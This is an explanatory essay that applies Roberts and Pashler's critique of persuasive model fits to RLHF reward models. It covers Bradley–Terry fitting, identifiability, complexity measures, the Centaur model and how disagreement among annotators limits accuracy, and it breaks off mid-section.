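# Does a reward model that fits human choices reveal what people value? Roberts and Pashler's critique of good fits

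## Reward models, human choices and what "fit" and "identify" mean

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores each answer or behaviour of an AI system. Developers fit it to preference data (records of which of two answers a person chose) and then train the system to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one of several kinds of training a language model goes through after learning to predict text. RLHF is appealing because most people can pick the better of two answers, though few could write down a formula for a good one.

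During training the score takes the place of human judgement, so it matters whether the score is right. The usual evidence that it is right is that the model predicts human choices well. In 2000 the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a close match to data is only weak evidence for a theory with adjustable parameters, and a reward model can have billions of them.

In an experiment at Google, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which fixes a network's starting values and the sample of text it learns from. They made five reward models from each copy, all fitted to the same records of people choosing between two replies from a digital assistant. The 25 models predicted choices not used in the fitting almost equally well. At the largest of the three sizes trained,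 they were right 69.2 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet one reward model in the study gave an above-average score to an off-topic reply of low true worth. Combining its score with those of other models reduced the error, so the others did not share it to the same degree. A developer who had picked that model for its accuracy would have had no warning of the error.

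### From comparisons to scores

The people who label preference data see a prompt and two candidate answers, and mark the one they prefer. Some projects also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes an eight-point scale that runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, which the developers reduced to a choice between the two before training. Both answers may be wrong, since the label records only which one the labeler preferred.

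To build the model, developers take a pretrained language model, called the base model, and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into a single number. They then adjust the parameters until the preferred answers tend to get the higher numbers. This requires a choice model, an assumption about how a person's values produce their choices, errors included, because people do not always choose the same way when they face the same pair twice. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

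$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If $r_A = 3$ and $r_B = 1$, the difference is 2 and the probability of choosing A is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives about 0.98.

Fitting means searching for the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. For each record, one takes the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, takes its logarithm, and adds up the results. The sum is the log-likelihood:

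$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ the chosen answer, $y_i^{-}$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the logistic function from the formula above. With a reward difference of 2, a person who picks A adds −0.13 to the sum, and a person who picks B adds −2.13. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that this amounts to logistic regression, a textbook method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with reward differences as the predictor. The novelty lies in the size of the function that supplies the differences.

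### Fit, accuracy and held-out accuracy

Fit is how closely a model's predicted choices match the recorded ones. One measure is likelihood. Another is accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model scores the person's chosen answer higher.

Reward models with the same accuracy can have different average log-likelihoods. Suppose people judge 100 pairs of answers, and in 88 of them they choose the answer that three reward models all score higher. Each model has an accuracy of 88 per cent. If the first model's two scores differ by 2 on every pair, its average log-likelihood is −0.37. If the second's differ by 0.2, its average is −0.62, and if the third's differ by 6, its average is −0.72. Tossing a coin gives −0.69. The third model does worse than the coin because it assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the higher-scoring answer in every pair, so its 12 misses greatly lower its average.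 Accuracy does not depend on the size of the score differences, but the later training of the AI system does.

A large network can match its training data partly by memorising them, so developers usually train on the data only once, Lambert reports. They also keep some of the choices out of fitting, and held-out accuracy is the share of these that the model predicts correctly. The held-out choices come from the same source as the rest, with the same kinds of prompt and answer and the same pool of people. The 69.2 per cent in the Google experiment is a held-out accuracy. Because people choose inconsistently, even the true reward function would not predict every choice. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, it would get 88 per cent right when the true difference on every pair is 2, and 69 per cent when the difference is 0.8.

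A reward model's accuracy also depends on which pairs are used to test it. In *Position* (2026), three reward models that score videos of robots agreed with people on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs when the task was to pick up an object and place it. As the tasks grew more complex, their accuracy fell towards random guessing. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) raises the same problem for language models. Benchmarks contain answers from systems other than the one in training, and the benchmark figure may mislead if those answers differ a lot from the ones the reward model will have to score. That paper also defines accuracy as agreement with the true reward, which is available only in simulations, while *Position* uses agreement with people's recorded rankings.

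### Training a policy against the score

A policy is a rule for acting or answering; in RLHF it is the language model that developers train to score well. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With no check on it, this would drive the policy towards whatever scores highest, sensible or not. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and maximise

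$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started as, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of its answers have moved. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Zhao derives the policy that solves this problem exactly:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

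Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so the effect of a scoring error also grows exponentially with its size. If the reward model overrates an off-topic answer by 2 points, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored rival are 7.4 times too high with $\beta = 1$ and about 3,000 times too high with $\beta = 0.25$. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that it does not directly address the errors in the reward model.

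A simpler use leaves the policy unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. Either way, the reward model scores answers that differ from those in its preference data. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was fitted on and the cases it is later used on. Held-out accuracy does not measure the effects of this shift, because held-out data come from the original source. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), summarizing earlier studies, warns that high accuracy on the original kind of data does not necessarily lead to a well-behaved policy.

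### What it means to identify a reward function

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) roughly describes the test as whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population that the data come from. Two values that could produce exactly the same population are observationally equivalent. Collecting more data reduces sampling error, but no sample, however large, can distinguish between such values.

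A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data of the kind being collected would only narrow it down to a set of possible values. Lewbel gives the example of a household budget. If a survey finds that people spend 30 per cent of their budget on food, the share they spend on clothing must lie between 0 and 70 per cent, because shares cannot be negative and must add up to 100. Asking more households about food would not narrow that range, but asking about clothing would.

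*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that reward functions are only partially identifiable from several kinds of data. In the simplest case, rewards of 3 and 1 give the same choice probability as rewards of 103 and 101, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between them. This ambiguity is harmless, because adding 100 to the reward for every answer to a prompt doesn't change the best policy.

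Gaps in coverage are more troublesome. Lewbel mentions an experimenter who sets the temperature and records the outcome. Unlimited runs would show what happens at the temperatures the experimenter can reach, but not at a million degrees. Similarly, if the process that supplies preference pairs never shows anyone an off-topic reply, the scores of such replies will depend on how the network extrapolates, even with more data from that process.

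What the data identify also depends on the assumptions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a choice probability of 0.88 implies a reward difference of 2. If the standard normal curve replaces the formula's logistic curve, the same probability implies a difference of about 1.2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which each answer has an average reward and a spread around it. Comparisons alone cannot identify the averages and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged. Adding data on the probability that each answer clears two fixed levels of quality identifies both.

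A developer who reports that a reward model "matches human preferences" could mean any of three things. The first is that the model fits the training data, which is measured by the likelihood of that data under the model. The second is that it predicts new choices from the same source, which is measured by held-out accuracy. The third is that it is the function that produced the choices, which neither measure can establish if some other function would have done equally well. The Google models predicted new choices about equally well, but where two of them rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders, at most one can be the function that produced the choices.

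### Demonstrations and comparisons

Researchers can infer a reward function from comparisons or from demonstrations, which are records of a person carrying out a task. Inverse reinforcement learning, which is older than RLHF, uses demonstrations. Lambert says that the two fields have the same broad aim, but that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning.

A demonstration shows which of many possible actions a person took. Skalse and colleagues explain that to infer a reward function from it, the researcher has to invert a model of how the person plans. A driver who takes the bridge every morning may like the view or may wrongly believe that the tunnel is slower. A researcher who sees only the route can't tell these explanations apart, and can infer little about how the driver would rank the other routes.

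In a comparison, the researcher chooses both options and the person only has to judge them. The researcher can therefore ask about answers the person could never have written, and about bad answers that no expert would demonstrate. But each choice carries very little information. Zhao imagines a rater who compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the cautious one to a shorter one that leaves out an important caveat. This choice doesn't show how much the rater cared about caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would pick. Training a reward model involves estimating how much each quality matters from many such choices, and the model's predictions beyond the range of the data are guesses.

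### Three meanings of "true utility"

An off-topic reply is bad on almost any view of what people want, but other disagreements are harder to judge. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but from different base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the model built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". Whether either model is wrong depends on what the scores are supposed to represent. A person's "true utility" may mean the function that generates their choices, what they would endorse on reflection, or what is good for them.

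These can differ within a single choice. Someone shows an assistant a business plan, receives a flattering review and a blunt one, and picks the flattering one. The function that generates this person's choices ranks flattery higher. A week later, with time to think, they may wish they had picked the blunt review. But the blunt review might still have harmed them if it had led them to drop a plan that would have worked.

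Comparisons give direct evidence only about the function that generates choices, and that function includes influences that few people would call values. Lambert notes that the way a screen displays the options can influence which one people prefer, and that preferences may shift while someone labels many examples in a row. A reward function that predicted all this perfectly would be an excellent account of labelling behaviour, but not necessarily of what people value. Zhao calls a reward a modelling device and distinguishes it from human values, and Lambert cites work in economics that connects inference from choices to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". To infer from people's choices what they would endorse, or what benefits them, one has to assume something about which choices were mistakes, because preference data do not mark them.

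## Roberts and Pashler's argument and the replies from psychologists

Psychologists who propose a mathematical theory usually leave some numbers in its equations open, called free parameters. They adjust these until the theory's curve runs close to the data, then present the close match as support for the theory. In 2000, Roberts and Pashler argued in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that this practice, which had been common for about fifty years, was a mistake.

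Three of their examples show how varied the practice was. Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland had built a neural network to reproduce the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. The network had many adjustable parameters, and they reset some of them for each of six sets of data. Zhuikov, Couvillon and Bitterman had used three equations and six parameters to explain how goldfish learn to avoid an electric shock. Rodgers and Rowe had used eight equations and twelve parameters to explain how teenagers come to kiss, pet and have intercourse for the first time. In their theory, teenagers pick up sexual behaviour from one another much as they would an infection. The main support for this theory was that its curves matched survey data on how common each behaviour was at different ages.

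### What a good fit leaves out

Readers of these papers learn that each theory can produce the results that occurred. Roberts and Pashler argue that readers also need to know how many possible results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether any of them was ever likely.

A spoof from 1976 shows why flexibility matters. Its author, "Sue Do Nihm", proposed a "polynomial law of sensation", on which the felt strength $m$ of a stimulus depends on its physical intensity $s$:

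$$m = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 s^2 + \dots + \beta_k s^k.$$

This curve has as many coefficients as there are data points, so it passes exactly through every point, wherever the points lie. The textbook chapter *Model Comparison* fits such a curve to noisy data from a simple logarithmic function. The curve fits the data perfectly but swings wildly between the points, and between two of the lowest intensities it goes off the top of the plot. The perfect fit is no evidence for the law, because the law would have fitted any other data just as well.

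Roberts and Pashler use a figure with four panels to show how a theory's flexibility and the precision of the data affect how strongly a good fit supports the theory. Each panel is a graph with one measure of behaviour on each axis. A shaded area covers the results that the theory allows, and a dot with error bars marks the observed result. The dot lies inside the shaded area in all four panels, so the theory always fits. In two panels, the shaded area is so large that almost any result would have fallen inside it, however precise the measurement. In another, the shaded area is narrow but the error bars extend far outside it, so the true value may well be one that the theory rules out. Only the remaining panel, which has a narrow shaded area and short error bars, shows strong evidence for the theory.

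Even a narrow prediction and precise data may not be enough to support a theory. A theory of skill might predict that people get faster at a task with practice. That prediction rules out half of the logically possible results, and a large experiment could confirm it beyond doubt. But nobody expected people to slow down, so the result gives no reason to prefer this theory to any other theory of skill. The philosopher Deborah Mayo states the general principle in terms of severe tests. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), she counts data as evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that did something to rule out the ways the claim could be false.

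### Two defences and an alternative

Modellers often point out that their theory has far fewer parameters than there are data points. This means the theory could not have fit every possible result, just as a polynomial with three coefficients cannot pass through ten arbitrary points. But the results it could not have fit may be ones that nobody thought possible. For example, if twenty survey figures rise smoothly with age, fitting them does not amount to twenty separate tests of a theory of adolescence.

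A count of parameters is also a poor guide to flexibility. The function $\sin(\omega t)$ has one parameter, yet with a suitable, perhaps enormous, $\omega$ it can match almost any list of numbers between −1 and 1 as closely as one likes. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models* that the history of statistical model evaluation shows that counting free parameters does not fully capture complexity.

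The other defence is that the theory fits better than its rivals. Roberts and Pashler reply that it may do so only because it is more flexible. Suppose memory fades according to $(1+t)^{-a}$, where $t$ is the time since learning, and a rival theory uses the curve $(b+t)^{-a}$. The rival includes the true curve as the special case $b = 1$, so it can never fit worse, and with noisy data it will nearly always fit a little better. Choosing between the theories on fit alone would then favour the wrong one.

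Roberts and Pashler propose a different procedure with three steps. First, the researcher works out what the theory predicts by varying all the parameters over their full ranges and recording every outcome. Second, the researcher assesses how firmly the actual results agree with those predictions, given the variability of the data. Third, the researcher asks whether other plausible results would have contradicted the theory.

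Psychologists have since developed methods for the first of these steps. One is parameter space partitioning, which searches the whole range of a model's parameter values for every pattern of choices that the model can generate. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* applies this method to a model of how people learn in that task, where they draw cards from four decks and gradually find out which decks pay. By the paper's standard, a model is too flexible if it generates both the patterns that people show and patterns that are logically possible but that no experiment has found.

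Roberts and Pashler also wrote that they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Roberts later repeated this in Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, adding that the practice was still common and was worse than useless, since it led people to believe that a theory had passed a real test. This historical claim is a challenge to defenders to find a counterexample, but it is weaker as evidence because it rests on what two critics of the practice were able to find. It also leaves open whether a good fit might be a useful early step for a theory that later gets better support.

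### Should theories begin with good fits?

Rodgers and Rowe, whose theory of teenage sexual behaviour had been one of Roberts and Pashler's examples, took up that possibility in 2002. They argued in the title of their reply that theory development should begin, but not end, with good empirical fits. On this view, a theory that cannot reproduce the known facts under any setting of its parameters needs repair before anyone spends money testing its bolder predictions.

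Roberts and Pashler answered in the same year that a fit means something only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. Both sides could accept that a bad fit counts against a theory, but they disagreed about whether a good fit should raise confidence in it. Roberts and Pashler have the better argument here, because requiring a good fit is useful only if it rules some theories out, and the polynomial law would always pass.

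Rodgers continued to defend model building more generally in *Statistical and Mathematical Modeling versus NHST?* (2010). He argues that psychology had matured by moving from testing a single "no effect" hypothesis to comparing models, using statistical tests to set the trade-off between fit and parsimony. His best examples are studies of siblings. Earlier research had compared children from different families and found that birth order was related to intelligence. When Rodgers and colleagues compared siblings within families, they found that most or perhaps all of the apparent effect came from differences between the families, such as the parents' education.

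This example is a good argument for models, but it also supports Roberts and Pashler. If birth order affected intelligence, the difference should have appeared between siblings in the same home. The comparison could have found a difference or not, and Rodgers credits the findings to strong research designs combined with statistical models.

The critics' standard may also suit physics better than psychology. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *ok i reread that classic paper by paul meehl and* (2026), discusses the psychologist Paul Meehl, who contrasted the precise predictions of physics with the vague, directional ones of social science. The post advises against telling psychologists to build and test strong, physics-like models, because such models are gross oversimplifications that help people think, and nobody expects them to fit reality. If that is right, a precise test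 will eventually reject every model in psychology, and researchers will learn little from the rejection. But if everyone already knows that a model is false in detail, a close fit to the data after adjusting its parameters cannot show that it is true.

### Penalties for complexity

Other psychologists tried to improve the use of fits by penalizing each model for its flexibility. Jay Myung and Mark Pitt did much to develop this approach. As *Model Comparison* explains, they traced flexibility to the number of free parameters, the form of the equation, and the range of values each parameter can take. The form matters even when the number of parameters is the same. For example, two models with equally many parameters describe how people identify a speech sound from what they hear and the lip movements they see. The one that combines these two sources nonlinearly can produce a wider variety of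 results.

The simplest penalties consider only the number of parameters. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, scores a model as

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2 \ln L + 2k,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the best parameter values, $k$ is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. An extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth having. The Bayesian information criterion replaces $2k$ with $k \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. With 100 observations an extra parameter must then raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.3.

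Normalized maximum likelihood also takes account of the form of the equation. It divides the model's best fit to the actual data by the sum of its best fits to all the data sets that could have occurred:

$$\mathrm{NML}(y) = \frac{\max_\theta\, p(y \mid \theta)}{\sum_{y'} \max_\theta\, p(y' \mid \theta)}.$$

Suppose someone chooses between A and B three times and picks A every time. One model allows the probability of choosing A to take any value, and another fixes it at 0.9. The free model fits perfectly, since a probability of 1 makes three choices of A certain. The fixed model gives that outcome a probability of only 0.73. But the free model would have fitted three choices of B just as well, and it can give exactly one or exactly two choices of A a probability of up to 0.44 each. Its highest probabilities for the four outcomes add up to 2.89, and dividing its fit by that total gives a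 score of 1/2.89, or 0.35. The fixed model's probabilities add up to 1, so its score stays at 0.73, higher than the free model's.

Cross-validation accounts for flexibility by scoring a model on held-out data. *Model Comparison* demonstrates this on simulated sets of 20 points, each set generated by a cubic curve with added noise. It fits polynomials of increasing order to 18 of the points and tests how well they predict the other two. The error on the 18 points keeps shrinking as the order rises, but the error on the other two is smallest near order three, the order of the true curve, and then grows because the more flexible polynomials fit the noise.

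In 2015, Veksler, Myers and Gluck proposed model flexibility analysis as a direct measure of how persuasive a single fit is. It calculates the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict. The four decks of the gambling task can be ranked by popularity in 24 ways. If one model can produce 6 of these rankings and another 18, their flexibilities are 0.25 and 0.75, so a match with people's actual ranking is more impressive for the first model.

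Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017), in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, rejected this measure as unreliable. Their most damaging point is that it can misjudge which of two nested models is more complex, even though the answer is obvious. Models are nested when one is a special case of the other, as $(1+t)^{-a}$ is of $(b+t)^{-a}$. A count of patterns also ignores how readily a model produces each one, so a ranking that appears under nearly every parameter setting counts the same as one that needs an exact setting. Evans and colleagues recommend normalized maximum likelihood, cross-validation or Bayes factors instead. A Bayes factor compares the probability of the data under two models, averaged over each model's parameter values according to how likely those values were assumed to be beforehand. A flexible model's probability is spread over many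 outcomes, which leaves less for the one that occurs.

### A possible failure and a plausible one

Better measures of complexity do not show whether other results were likely, which is the last of Roberts and Pashler's questions. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, argues that complexity shows only that a bad fit was possible, and that a good fit is persuasive only if a bad one was plausible.

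*Half of a parameter* illustrates the difference with two models of response times. Each has one free parameter, the average time people take to respond to a stimulus. One model allows any average, while the other rules out negative averages because nobody can respond to a stimulus before it appears. AIC gives both the same penalty, since each has one parameter. A measure that depends on the parameter's range treats the restricted model as simpler, because it can account for only half as many patterns of data.

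Suppose that people then take 500 milliseconds on average. Both models fit, and the range-sensitive measure scores the restricted one higher. That ranking is sensible, but the restricted model has not survived a severe test, because only negative times could have refuted it, and those were never going to occur.

Another theory might predict an average between 480 and 520 milliseconds. If earlier experiments with similar tasks gave averages spread evenly between 300 and 900, a result drawn from that spread would have about a 7 per cent chance of falling in the predicted range. An average of 500 would then be good evidence for the theory.

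Vanpaemel's method makes this reasoning explicit with two distributions. The prior predictive describes the results expected under the theory, given its prior assumptions about which parameter values are likely. The data prior describes which results are plausible before the experiment, which in the example is the even spread from 300 to 900. A test is strong when much of the data prior lies outside what the theory predicts.

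The difficulty is choosing the data prior. A researcher who thought that only averages between 450 and 550 were plausible would put the chance of a lucky match at 40 per cent, and would find the same result much less impressive. Vanpaemel's method makes this disagreement explicit but cannot settle it. A complexity penalty hides the disagreement because it treats results that nobody expected the same as results that seemed likely.

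### Centaur: prediction without explanation?

The dispute revived in 2025 over a model far more flexible than anything Roberts and Pashler had discussed. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues built the model, Centaur, by further training the language model Llama on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Given a written description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts what the participant will do next. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than established psychological models did. It also predicted choices reasonably well in some experiments whose cover story or structure the team had changed.

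Memorising noise cannot explain this success, because Centaur's predictions could have failed on new participants. The success shows that people's choices in these experiments follow regularities that a large network can learn. But if people had chosen quite differently, the same training would have produced a network that predicted those choices instead. The method therefore rules out very little about how the mind works, which is the core of the critics' complaint that prediction is not explanation.

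Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues gave Centaur tasks in which human limits are well known. It could recall 256 digits, while people can recall about seven. A process that explained human choices would presumably have something like human memory, so Centaur seems to reach its predictions by a different process.

A language model could predict an experiment's results without modelling the mind if the text it learned from included them. *CogGym* (2026), which compares language models with people across many experiments, checks for this by showing a model the instructions and questions from a study, with the title, authors and human data removed, and asking it to identify the paper from memory. *CogGym* also found that two leading models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments. Both models may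 have learned the same facts about human thinking, but training on the same published results would produce the same pattern.

A wrong model can also predict unseen data better than the right one. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this in a setting where the right model was known. The researchers adjusted each of 20 computer-vision models to predict people's judgements of which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements and tested how well all 20 predicted them. Even with millions of artificial judgements, the model that had generated them was the best predictor less than 80 per cent of the time. The adjustment had made the models flexible enough to match one another's predictions.

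Centaur's developers reasonably reply that a good predictor can help people find explanations. They used Centaur to find choices that were predictable but that a simple rule for comparing two products had failed to predict. They then revised the rule until it predicted about as well as Centaur and was still short enough to state in words.

Other work automates the search for explicit theories, including *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) and *auto-psych* (2026). In *auto-psych*, AI agents propose small models with named parts and run experiments to choose between them. The researchers ran the process three times and checked each winning model on data from the other runs. One winner had six parameters and accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in those data, compared with 50 per cent for the best starting model. Another run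 produced a model only slightly better than its starting models. The researchers refitted the parameters to the new data before scoring, so the check supports the form of the winning equations more than the parameter values from the original run.

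## The case that the argument applies to reward models

Roberts and Pashler wrote about theories in psychology and did not discuss reward models. Applying their argument to reward models is an inference from their premises, and it is only as good as the analogy between the two cases. The cases look alike because in each, a researcher adjusts the parameters of a function until its predictions come close to recorded behaviour, then treats the match as a reason to trust the function. One can therefore ask which choices a reward model could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those choices out, and whether any plausible choices would have counted against the model.

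*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Developers usually train such a model by rewarding it when its verdict matches the human label. But there are only two possible verdicts, so a model can reach the right one with an unreliable critique, and the training then reinforces that critique too. In mathematics, a bad method seldom produces the right answer by luck, so a right answer is better evidence of a good method.

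### What a single score cannot fit

Commenting on Centaur in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute called most frontier models "flexible enough to fit almost any pattern". We can be more exact about the usual kind of reward model, which gives each answer a single score and so cannot produce every pattern of choices.

Suppose people choose answer A over B 88 per cent of the time, and B over C 88 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both reward differences are 2, so the difference between A and C is 4. The model therefore predicts that people choose A over C 98 per cent of the time, which is a demanding prediction. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines looser conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that people choose A over C at least half the time, and strong stochastic transitivity requires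 at least 88 per cent here. If the real figure were 70 per cent, no set of Bradley–Terry scores could match all three results.

The model also rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The score differences A minus B, B minus C and C minus A must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. If the three preferences are equally strong, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts that each answer in a pair has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a Bradley–Terry reward model does no better than guessing on such preferences.

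Their own model describes each answer by several numbers instead of one. With two numbers, each answer is an arrow on a plane, and the predicted preference between two answers depends on which way one has to turn to get from one arrow to the other. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle can then represent a circular preference, in which each answer beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors. The model learned such preferences almost perfectly. But the paper also proves that, with enough numbers per answer, the model can represent any pattern of preferences between pairs, which makes its good fit less impressive by Roberts and Pashler's standard.

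The Bradley–Terry model rules out some patterns, but the usual preference data cannot reveal them. In many datasets each prompt comes with two answers, so each answer has only one rival and the comparisons never form a loop. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests cannot detect lack of fit when the comparisons contain no loops. Their theorem concerns data that record how much better one item is than another, but the same reasoning applies to simple choices. One can give any answer a score of zero, then set its rival's score to match how often people chose it. Without loops, this never leads back to an answer that already has a score, so no contradiction can arise.

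With 10,000 prompts and two answers to each, a function free to give any text any score could match all $2^{10{,}000}$ possible sets of choices, so the ban on circles would exclude none of them. Singh and Davidov did find circular patterns in results from the National Basketball Association, where each team plays many others that also play one another.

Real networks come close to this freedom. Deep networks can memorise even random labels, which is one reason theorists such as Zhao ask how they predict new cases at all. They can also match human choices in many different ways. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) fitted seven network designs to people's choices in the Horizon Task, a gambling experiment, and compared them with a standard cognitive model that has only a few parameters. It measured fit with a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. The cognitive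 model scored 0.217, and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. Some of this gain may come from real regularities that the cognitive model treats as noise. But four of the networks scored within 0.013 of one another, even though two of them process earlier choices quite differently from the other two. The fit therefore favours the networks over the cognitive model but gives little reason to choose between these four.

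### How disagreement between judges limits accuracy

Noisy data make it harder to rule anything out, and people who compare answers often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several annotators judged the same pairs of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2, even though the researchers had set aside pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

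Carelessness explains little of the disagreement. The researchers examined samples of the disagreements and attributed most of them to personal taste or an unclear prompt. Differences over how much detail an answer should give contributed to 38 per cent of the sampled disagreements from MultiPref and 44 per cent of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 per cent respectively.

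Disagreement among people limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. If 70 per cent of people prefer answer A, a model that predicts one randomly chosen person's choice can be right at most 70 per cent of the time. The limit is higher for predicting a panel's majority verdict, because a majority of five people drawn at random from this population would favour A 84 per cent of the time. A developer therefore has to compare a reported accuracy with the limit for the same target.

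*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of professional designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, shows how easily the two targets get mixed up. Five raters judge each pair, and the paper sets the ceiling at 74.1 per cent, the average rate at which a rater agrees with the panel's majority. It treats any accuracy above 78 per cent as suspect, most likely a sign that test data leaked into training or that the labels are wrong. But the calculation includes each rater's own vote in the majority. When the panel splits three to two, agreement is therefore 60 per cent. If each rater is compared with only the other four, the three in the majority each face a tie, and the two in the minority are each outvoted three to one. Agreement is then only 30 per cent if a coin settles the ties. The 74.1 per cent ceiling therefore overstates how well one rater predicts the others. It is also not a strict limit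 on models, since a model might predict the majority better than a typical rater does.

Ceilings also depend heavily on the material. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) measured how often individual listeners agreed with the majority about which of two speech clips was better, counting only pairs with a clear majority. They agreed 89 per cent of the time on a set of clips with many audible flaws, and 76 per cent of the time on clips from four commercial systems. For the commercial clips, the researchers also split each pair's fifteen listeners randomly into halves. The two halves reached the same verdict only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, so a model could fit those verdicts only by fitting noise.

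Models tend to do best where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators rated each reply in a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the replies. A language model judge choosing between two verdicts was right on 93 per cent of those replies, but on about 76 per cent of the replies where only a plurality of annotators agreed.

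However, low accuracy does not always mean that a model has reached the human ceiling. *Preference learning in shades of gray* trained ten language models as reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Giving the models four extra features (the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84, so the earlier plateau was not due to inconsistent annotators.

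Noise is the easiest of Roberts and Pashler's concerns to deal with, because collecting more choices reduces its effect. With 10,000 held-out choices, the standard error of an accuracy near 70 per cent is about half a percentage point. But rare errors barely change an average. Suppose a reward model ranks the answers the wrong way round in one pair out of 200, and people pick the better answer in such pairs 88 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy on those pairs is then 12 per cent instead of 88, which lowers its overall accuracy by 0.4 points. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.6 points among the largest Google reward models.

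### Correct answers or long ones?

If people had made the opposite choice in every pair, multiplying every score by −1 would have given a reward model that fitted those choices exactly as well. A close fit alone is therefore not evidence that people prefer good answers. The direction of the preference comes entirely from the data. It is harder to tell whether a model with different values would have fitted the choices people did make.

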